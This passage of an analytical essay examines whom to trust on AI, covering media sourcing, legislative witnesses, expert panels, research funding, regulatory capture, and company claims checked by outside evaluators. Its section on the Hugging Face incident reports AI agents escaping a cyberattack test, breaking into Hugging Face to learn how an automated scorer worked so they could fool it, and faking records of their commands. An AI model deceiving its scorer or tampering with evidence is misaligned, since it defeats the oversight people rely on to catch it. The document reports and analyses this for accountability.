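| The New York Times, early 2024 | 67% | Not given separately |

These figures don't establish that American journalists defer to companies more than German ones do. Barakat covered all AI news, including lawsuits and business stories in which a reporter has to quote the companies involved, while the German team looked only at coverage of text generators.

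Attention is also very unequal among company leaders. In 12,000 articles from 2025, Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Huang 13% and Amodei 4%, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Carma sells media monitoring, and its figures include critical articles. Amodei's small share is some evidence that warning about AI doesn't reliably bring publicity, although Altman and Musk have given warnings too.

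An article's tone is correlated with its choice of sources. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with such a stake.

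A journalist who is already writing about a promising product will call its maker, and one who is writing about a scandal will call the critics, so positive articles that cite companies don't show that the companies persuaded the journalists. The newspaper also matters, since 58% of The Wall Street Journal's articles were mainly positive, twice the share in The Washington Post. And journalists can resist their sources. Of The New York Times' articles that cited only invested people, 38% were still mainly negative because the writers added their own criticism.

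Articles that cited experts from outside companies were only slightly less positive than articles that cited company sources (43% against 51%). Many articles cited both, which brings the two figures closer. Vicsek et al. also point out that university researchers often describe systems they are developing, and that some hope to attract funding.

### Who legislators invite

The US Congress heard from 5 witnesses on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academia's share fell to 15%. If the 2025 percentages refer to the 102 witnesses, about 38 came from companies and 15 from universities, which means Congress heard from about three times as many academics in 2025 as witnesses of any kind in 2017.

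No share of five people comes to 13%, so the claim that industry's share nearly tripled must use some other starting point, perhaps several years combined. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the change as a fall in the presence of "neutral academics", but a professor can have company grants or own a company.

Witnesses are often hard to assign to a single group. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. She says that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. At the first three hearings, five of the nine witnesses worked for AI or chip companies, including Altman and Amodei. The other four were academics, including Bengio, Russell and Marcus, but Marcus had also founded AI companies. The sixth hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", featured people who had worked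 at AI companies and came to criticize them. The number of industry witnesses depends heavily on whether these people are counted as industry or as critics.

A similar problem affects The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, a 2023 opinion piece about a Senate forum on AI. It complains that only three attendees were researchers, ethicists or advocates. One of the three was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

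An invitation to testify is also weak evidence that a committee thinks the witness knows the most. Legislators call witnesses partly to learn from them and partly to send a message to colleagues, lobbyists and voters. A senator who wants to look serious about AI gets more press coverage by calling Sam Altman than by calling the engineer who tested OpenAI's latest model.

International bodies invite executives too. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Both had access to systems that nobody outside their companies had seen, but they spoke as executives. When the Council held its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, its two outside speakers were Clark and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

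### How official panels choose experts

Zeng also belongs to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Bengio. The 30 countries that Britain invited to its 2023 AI Safety Summit each nominate one member, as do the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so these governments and organisations decide who counts as an expert for the panel.

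In July 2025 the panel had 31 members and two vacancies. Most were officials or government advisers, and a few were professors. The American member was a government lawyer. Two members held company posts, as chief technology officer of Sony and managing director of LobsterTel. None worked for a company that builds the most capable language models.

The panel's members advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries, but they don't write it. A lawyer at the US Department of Commerce may be better at promoting the findings than a professor of machine learning would be. The panel's membership is therefore better evidence of which governments have endorsed the process than of what the most knowledgeable people think.

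The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, has a definition closer to the usual one. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments or employers.

| | Advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate a member | The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
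| Criterion | Nomination | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, with a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes |
| Limit on industry | None in the published membership terms | No ban, but no more than two members from the same organization |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule in the published membership terms | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts |

The UN allows no more than two panel members from the same company, but twenty companies could still in theory fill the whole panel. Its limit of two members per nationality probably restricts industry more, because most of the companies that build the most capable systems are American. This reduces the risk that a few firms in California will dominate the panel, but it also means that few members can have seen those firms' work from the inside.

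The disclosure rule is useful mainly before the appointment, when the General Assembly can still reject a candidate. Disclosure helps less once the panel is at work. In Cain and his colleagues' experiment with the jars of coins, people who knew about an adviser's conflict didn't discount his advice enough. The rule also depends on what members consider a conflict. A professor whose laboratory runs on computing time donated by Microsoft may consider the donation ordinary equipment and not disclose it.

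### Who pays for the research

Companies now do most of the research that requires large AI systems. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with about 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. According to more recent Stanford figures reported by SiliconANGLE, private companies make more than 90% of notable models. They released 80 of last year's 95 most notable models without the code used to train them, so outsiders can't fully check how they were made. O'Donovan and colleagues say AI research was already becoming "rapidly privatised" when they ran their survey in 2024.

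Company money also reaches people who stay at universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. That figure counts a professor who once had a student fellowship from Google the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google's funding every year.

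Wealthy technology donors are a second source of money for AI safety research. Over the past decade, they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to make elite institutions take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The people they supported took jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the parts of this community reinforce one another. Web forums and career advice bring people in, forecasts and research papers give them shared claims, and prize competitions reward work on questions the community already considers important.

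The Clark Center Forum puts this year's AI investment boom at $800 billion, roughly a thousand times what these donors spent in a decade. But hardly any of that money pays for arguments about extinction, and a few donors can have a great deal of influence on that subject.

Money can also buy an audience for these arguments. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about existential risk, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It also paid popular YouTubers to cover the subject, and one of their videos got 1.6 million views in 2025. A viewer who hears the same warning from three presenters may take it for three separate opinions, even if one organization paid for all three videos.

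Some experts have had money from both sources. The Citizens, a campaign group, investigated people involved in the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. It wrote that Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, had received about $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016, and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. It also listed five grants worth $2.34 million to another taskforce member, David Krueger, from funders linked to effective altruism. The Citizens opposes both Big Tech and effective altruism, and it presents these sums as evidence that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". The grants are evidence of conflicts, but we can't tell from them what Bengio or Krueger would have said without the money. Google's grants did not stop Bengio from later becoming one of the best-known critics of the race between AI companies, including Google.

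Critics of the worried camp have funders and financial interests too. Marcus sold an AI company to Uber in 2016. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. These foundations have long funded work on discrimination and inequality, the harms Gebru emphasizes. If a grant from people who worry about extinction is a reason to discount Krueger, then Gebru's funding is the same kind of reason to discount her.

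### What funding does to findings

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsors get the results they want. In 2017, Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. They reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to favour it in their overall conclusions. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

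As with the cancer drug studies that Goldman cites, part of the gap may come from companies' choice of which products to test. But Lundh and colleagues also checked whether each study's conclusions matched its own results, and found that they matched only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies. The choice of product can't explain why a conclusion is more favorable than the study's results, so sponsorship probably affects how researchers describe what they find, at least in medicine.

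Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for AI. It would need many studies of the same question, some funded by companies and some not, and a way to tell which results favoured the funder. Medical researchers can check whether patients recovered, but AI safety researchers often disagree about what a good result would look like, and their published studies seldom address exactly the same question. Companies also support research in ways that are hard to trace, such as free computing time or early access to a model. The figures from Vicsek et al. are about the tone of newspaper articles, so they can't substitute for such a test.

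Without such a test, it is easy to mistake selection for influence. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, and a donor who agrees gives grants to 20 of those 50. All 20 grant recipients are worried, compared with 30 of the other 80 researchers, or 37.5%. The gap comes entirely from the donor's choice of whom to fund, but it could look as if the grants had a powerful effect on opinion.

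To measure influence, the donor could choose 20 of the 100 at random. About 10 of them would be worried at the start. If 15 were worried two years later, and opinion among the other 80 hadn't moved, the money would be the likely reason. The experiment is possible, because funders sometimes award grants by lottery when they have more good applications than money. An easier method would be to compare what researchers published before and after they got a grant, although someone whose views are already changing may look for a new funder.

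Choosing whom to fund can distort public debate even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose that half of a field's 100 researchers are worried about AI risk, and that 20 of the worried ones have grants that let them write three papers each while everyone else writes one. Worried researchers then write 90 of the 140 papers, or 64%, and a reader who judged opinion by the number of papers would overestimate how worried the field is. A company creates the opposite distortion when it gives jobs, computers and publicity to researchers who are optimistic about its products. Readers should therefore count people rather than papers to learn what a field thinks, and examine the paper itself to judge whether it is right.

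### The case for consulting companies, and the danger of capture

Governments have a good reason to consult AI companies, because only they know what their unreleased models can do, what a safeguard costs and how often it fails. If a legislature regulates models above a certain size without asking how large next year's models will be, its law may cover almost every model or almost none. Evaluators and academics can supply some of this information, but often only what a company has let them see.

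The danger is regulatory capture, in which the government ends up serving the industry it is supposed to regulate. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this might happen. The experts worried that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems the government considers, but also mentioned lobbying, the funding of academics, and control over information. These interviews can't measure how much influence companies have.

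Leach thinks companies do much of this by shaping how legislators understand the technology. She cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen privacy hearings before one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. At every hearing, industry executives described privacy as giving users choice and control, which leaves companies free to collect data from anyone who clicks "agree". Waldman found the same idea in government, and the Federal Trade Commission often adopted the industry's practices in its own guidance. These findings are consistent with capture, but officials might also have found the idea persuasive or convenient.

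Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* reported in 2023 that witnesses at the early hearings on AI routinely told Congress to regulate it according to its riskiest uses, such as medical diagnosis. This approach suits a company that sells a general-purpose model, because much of the responsibility then falls on the organization that uses it, such as a hospital. It can still be good policy, since the same model may be harmless in a video game and dangerous in an operating theatre.

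People who accuse AI companies of capture disagree about what the companies want. The Citizens claims that big companies talk about a distant apocalypse to draw attention away from present harms and to keep out smaller competitors, which couldn't afford to comply with strict rules. The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues mostly feared the opposite, that rules would be too weak. Both could be true of different companies. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as signs of capture, nothing a company does could disprove the accusation, so it has little value. The accusation can be tested when it is about a particular clause, by checking whether a company wrote the clause and whether it costs that company less than its rivals. Wiblin's complaint about the 45-day limit in the draft that Anthropic circulated is about a particular clause, so anyone with the text can check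 it.

It can be hard to tell whose interests a recommendation serves. In 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed that the US government fund a national infrastructure for AI research. Leach, following the researcher Meredith Whittaker, sees this as public money for the kind of huge models that benefit the industry. Many academics also wanted it, because it would give them computers they didn't have to borrow from Google or Microsoft. The proposal could have made both companies richer and universities more independent.

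Governments can reduce the danger by separating information about AI systems from advice about what to do, which hearings usually mix. A committee could require companies to hand over test results and answer written questions, with penalties for false answers, and then ask people without a stake to recommend a policy. It could also ask rival companies to check each other's claims, since Google has a strong incentive to point out a flaw in OpenAI's figures. These checks wouldn't work when all the companies share an interest, such as avoiding liability for harm their models cause.

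It also requires legislators to give up the idea that only people who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Leach cites Schneider (2024) for this idea and does not attribute it to any single company. If it were true, AI companies would have to write their own rules. But deciding who should pay when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice takes knowledge of law, medicine and insurance, and the companies' engineers have no special expertise in any of them. Legislators do need staff with enough interactional expertise to follow the engineers' answers and notice which questions they have avoided.

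## Company claims about AI systems compared with outside checks

Legislators and journalists learn much of what they know about the newest AI systems from the companies that build them. How far they should believe those companies depends partly on what outside checks find. In 2026 outsiders had a chance to examine four prominent claims, two by OpenAI and two by Anthropic.

### Two scores for one model

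In September 2026 OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. The company claims in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 test with a score of 99.9%. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting.

ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with one "harness" and 62.7% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information carries over from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes the model selects carry over. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

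| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, so its memory affected its score on this test more than its reasoning effort did.

ARC Prize measured the same 99.9% score for Astra that OpenAI reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that any developer can use the features behind it. But OpenAI's comparison with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not like-for-like. The launch post lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI did mention Astra's harness in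 a footnote and said the settings better match real-world use. The Next Web admits that it had printed the mismatched comparison itself. It adds that Nvidia has built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, listed at 30.2% in OpenAI's post, completes every level.

OpenAI also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who says that Astra effectively reached human parity on the test. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize measured this with the adapter. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, and was wrong on this test. It still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

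Some of OpenAI's other numbers changed after the launch. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found changes to five measures. Astra's rate of made-up answers on one test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back to 4.2%. The score of a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. That reasonably explains small changes, but it is also a reason not to take a lead of two or three points seriously.

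### Who discovered an enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

Both statements could be true. "Helped" could mean Claude supplied the central idea or organized results the researchers already had. If the group gave Claude unpublished findings, some of what looked like Claude's insight may have been theirs. In its complaint, the group takes for granted that the system exists, so the dispute is about credit, not the biology.

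Dated records could mostly settle how much Claude contributed, if they showed what the Copenhagen group knew before it consulted Claude, what it told Claude, and what Claude added. Until someone neutral compares such records, a reader can accept that Claude played some part but can't say how large. The group knows the work better than almost anyone, but it isn't neutral, because scientists build careers on being first. Anthropic isn't neutral either, because it sells Claude to laboratories and would like them to think of Claude as a discoverer.

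### What it means for Claude to lead research

Also in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

A percentage like this depends heavily on how people divide and weigh the work. Suppose a team finishes four tasks in a month. Claude leads three that take a day each, and a person leads one that takes 27 days. Claude has led 75% of the tasks but only 10% of the working time. The percentage also depends on the rater. A model that gives too much credit to whoever wrote the code, and too little to whoever decided what was worth trying, would inflate Claude's share. If the rating method stayed the same from February to August, the increase is more informative than the level, because a constant bias couldn't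 easily explain a rise from 1% to 26%.

The closest outside evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol.

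The study doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, because two papers are a tiny sample and the judges were comparing the agents' work with their own. The agents also worked on open-ended questions, while much of the research inside a company consists of narrower tasks with a supervisor nearby. The study does undermine a stronger claim that readers might take from the word "leads", that Claude could do a quarter of Anthropic's research without people. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that OpenAI's models had made little progress on that company's real research tasks, but his evidence isn't about Claude.

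No outsider appears to have checked Anthropic's 26% estimate itself. To do so, an outsider would need to see a sample of the rated work and rate it again without knowing Claude's ratings.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The fourth claim is about a motive. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a "flag". The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from this test.

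OpenAI's first account (2026), published on 21 July, described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and had broken in to get the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave a different explanation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up a shared message board. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

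A company could stop agents from stealing answers by storing them somewhere safer. Agents that tamper with the evidence of what they did are harder to deal with, because people rely on that evidence to catch them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, although every case they noticed was a small test.

On the day the investigators published, OpenAI released its own fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company agrees that most of the agents already had the correct flag and were worried about the scorer. It adds that its version of the scorer never made the check the agents feared, so the attack could not have raised their scores. But it still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, which is closer to its July account.

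The agreement between OpenAI, METR and Redwood on the motive is weaker confirmation than agreement between three independent sources would be. OpenAI supplied the investigators' data, and the investigation informed OpenAI's report. METR and Redwood wrote a joint report, and METR's copy describes Greenblatt as working under contract to METR.

OpenAI also revised its description of the main model. In July it called the model "pre-release", and a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, for about 5%.

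The most damaging facts came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI found out three days later that its own agents were responsible.

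These statements go against the company's interest, so they are probably true, but no outsider has confirmed that they are complete. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and how it handled its own inquiry. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms, as telling agents to use one specified flaw and warning that they would fail if they used another.

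### Checkers' mistakes and interests

Outside checkers get things wrong too, and some have had closer ties to the companies than their readers knew. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on them, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but its access made it possible to do so.

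Epoch published a corrected version of the exam in June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Some errors were probably less serious, but scores from before the correction are still hard to compare with the 97.6% that Astra got on the hardest part of the new version. Epoch deserves credit for publishing the correction even though it made its earlier work look worse.

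METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It got three incompatible figures and warned that they were not robust. Publishing all three was more honest than choosing one, but it also lets anyone who wants Sol to look weak or strong quote a figure from a respected evaluator.

The Hugging Face investigators made mistakes that they caught only because they had more time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the agents' messages, was a project stage. It was an agent's name, and the agent that used it most was coordinating hundreds of others. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they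 had 1,196, which OpenAI had selected with a simpler, broader search.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

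Evaluators have conflicting incentives. ARC Prize and Epoch gain attention when a company cites their tests, and OpenAI's launch post quotes a staff member from each. METR needs companies to keep inviting it in. Its investigators write that concern about discouraging other companies from asking for outside help affected their judgment calls while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator could also gain from alarming results, because governments and donors have less reason to support evaluators if nothing ever goes wrong.

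### What independence requires

Besides payment and access, an evaluator's independence depends on whether it can publish freely and who chooses the questions. A check can be more independent in some of these respects than in others.

Money is the most familiar of the four. METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. This access wasn't income, but the investigators could hardly have done the work without it, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's generosity.

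METR has published a standard for the access that people investigating an incident need. According to The Decoder, they need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or rebuild the environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. The outside investigators at OpenAI had about half of this access. They got most of the transcripts and talked in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit.

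Freedom to publish has improved, at least for METR. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain one of the company's open models for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) warned readers that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had reviewed and approved its post. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the terms. But the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it hadn't, except where noted in the text.

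Choosing the questions may matter most, because an evaluator can answer every question correctly and still leave out the one that would embarrass the company. The Hugging Face investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was fair, since about a third of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, but it was also the one most likely to put some of the blame on a test that OpenAI hadn't made.

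| Checker | Access | Freedom to publish | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, on Astra | Ran the model but couldn't see its hidden reasoning | Published both scores on launch day | Its own test |
| Copenhagen group, on the enzymes | Its own research | Spoke publicly | Its own, as a party to the dispute |
| Kirgis and colleagues, on AI research | Ran AI agents but didn't examine Anthropic's research | Published a paper | Their own |
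| METR and Redwood, on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |

ARC Prize ranks highest overall because it used its own test and needed little from OpenAI beyond the chance to run the model. The Copenhagen group ranks lowest, despite its knowledge, because it was defending its own claim. Kirgis and colleagues could work as they chose, but they could only test something similar to Anthropic's claim. METR and Redwood saw by far the most but accepted the most restrictions to do so.

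### Embedded evaluators in practice

In September 2026 Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company and are supposed to have access without those restrictions. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to them.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do the job honestly, but it does not meet that standard, and a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

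The right to publish caused more trouble. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports and said that it only removes confidential information. But another of Reuters' sources noted that the information a company wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a risk.

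By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers much the same access as its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says they have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block them, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the request was justified.

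On paper, these terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in August, but so far they apply to nobody else. Anthropic has created three levels of evaluator, and those on the lowest, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. Six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm could benefit from a bigger market for audits, but his point about workload is hard to dispute. Another danger is that researchers who share an office for months with the people they assess may come to see things as they do.

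OpenAI has moved more slowly. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors in October and had just fired three employees for what it called breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe Balesni and Korbak, they will tell evaluators less, and even an evaluator working in OpenAI's offices would then learn little that the company hadn't chosen to show it.

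The arrangement is still voluntary, and Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked. Its first real test will come when METR publishes a report that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

### Executive and technical voices in the four cases

None of the four claims turned out to be simply false. ARC Prize confirmed the 99.9%, the enzyme system seems to exist, nobody has refuted the 26%, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. The checks mostly undercut the meaning a reader would naturally give to "saturates", "helped", "leads" and "to obtain test solutions". Companies chose those words for public announcements, where they speak much as an executive does. The details that limited the claims came from people who had done or examined the technical work, including some company staff. OpenAI's engineers presumably knew which harness had produced each score,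 and its researchers answered the investigators' questions about the break-in.

The footnotes and technical reports behind an announcement therefore deserve more weight than its headline. But technical experts aren't always reliable. Both the Copenhagen researchers and the Anthropic staff who decided how to count what Claude "leads" have a stake in the answer.

### Why the cases give no error rate

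These four cases can't be used to estimate what fraction of AI companies' claims are misleading. They became well known because somebody disputed them or because they were alarming. Claims that a checker quietly confirmed got no news coverage, and neither did false claims that nobody checked.

Suppose companies make 1,000 claims in a year. Outsiders examine the 20 that look most doubtful and find 10 misleading. That is half of the claims they examined, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 1% to 99%, because nobody has checked the other 980.

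OpenAI's launch post has 40 scores for Astra in its tables. A funder could choose ten of them at random, pay an evaluator to repeat the tests, and publish the results whatever they were. Doing the same for every major launch over two or three years would produce an error rate, at least for test scores. But OpenAI labels eight of the 40 as internal, so an outsider would need its help to repeat those. Those eight include four of the six alignment scores, which include how often Astra gets round restrictions and how often it makes things up.

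## Warnings from executives and employees about their own industry

Evaluators can repeat a test or read the record of a break-in, but they can't check a warning that future AI might kill everyone. Some people who give that warning make their living from AI. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares less than a month later. Readers who can't judge the danger can still ask why people in the industry talk about it.

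### Five explanations

Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, attributes AI executives' warnings to fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and some ego. The article adds that the executives may simply be honest. Critics also suggest that the executives want rules that burden rivals and want to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Executives would be expected to act differently depending on which of the main explanations is true.

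| Why an executive might warn | What the executive should then do |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Give the same warning in private and to investors, and give up money or speed even when nobody is watching |
| Marketing | Stress how powerful the product is, and keep selling it |
| Fundraising | Warn loudest when asking investors for money |
| Rules that burden rivals | Support rules that cost competitors more, and resist rules that would restrict the company itself |
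| Protection from blame | Put general warnings on record, and act mainly after an incident or an official inquiry |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. An executive might sincerely fear AI and also choose a convenient time to say so. As with the likelihood ratios for testimony, an act is evidence for one explanation only if it would be less likely under the others.

If the warnings are advertising aimed at the public, they have worked badly. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately fear a movement to ban it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". But investors and large companies may take the same warnings as a sign that the product is powerful.

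### The 2023 statement and Hinton's departure

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as well as Hinton, Bengio, Russell and dozens of other professors. The center lists Amodei and Hassabis under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", although all three signed as chief executives. A count of the scientists on the list therefore includes some executives.

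An executive's signature is consistent with all five explanations, because the statement didn't commit anyone to any action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, so he could sign and keep building models as fast as before. The professors' signatures are more informative because most of the professors had no AI product to sell, so marketing can't explain why they signed. Some did have grants or reputations that depended on the subject.

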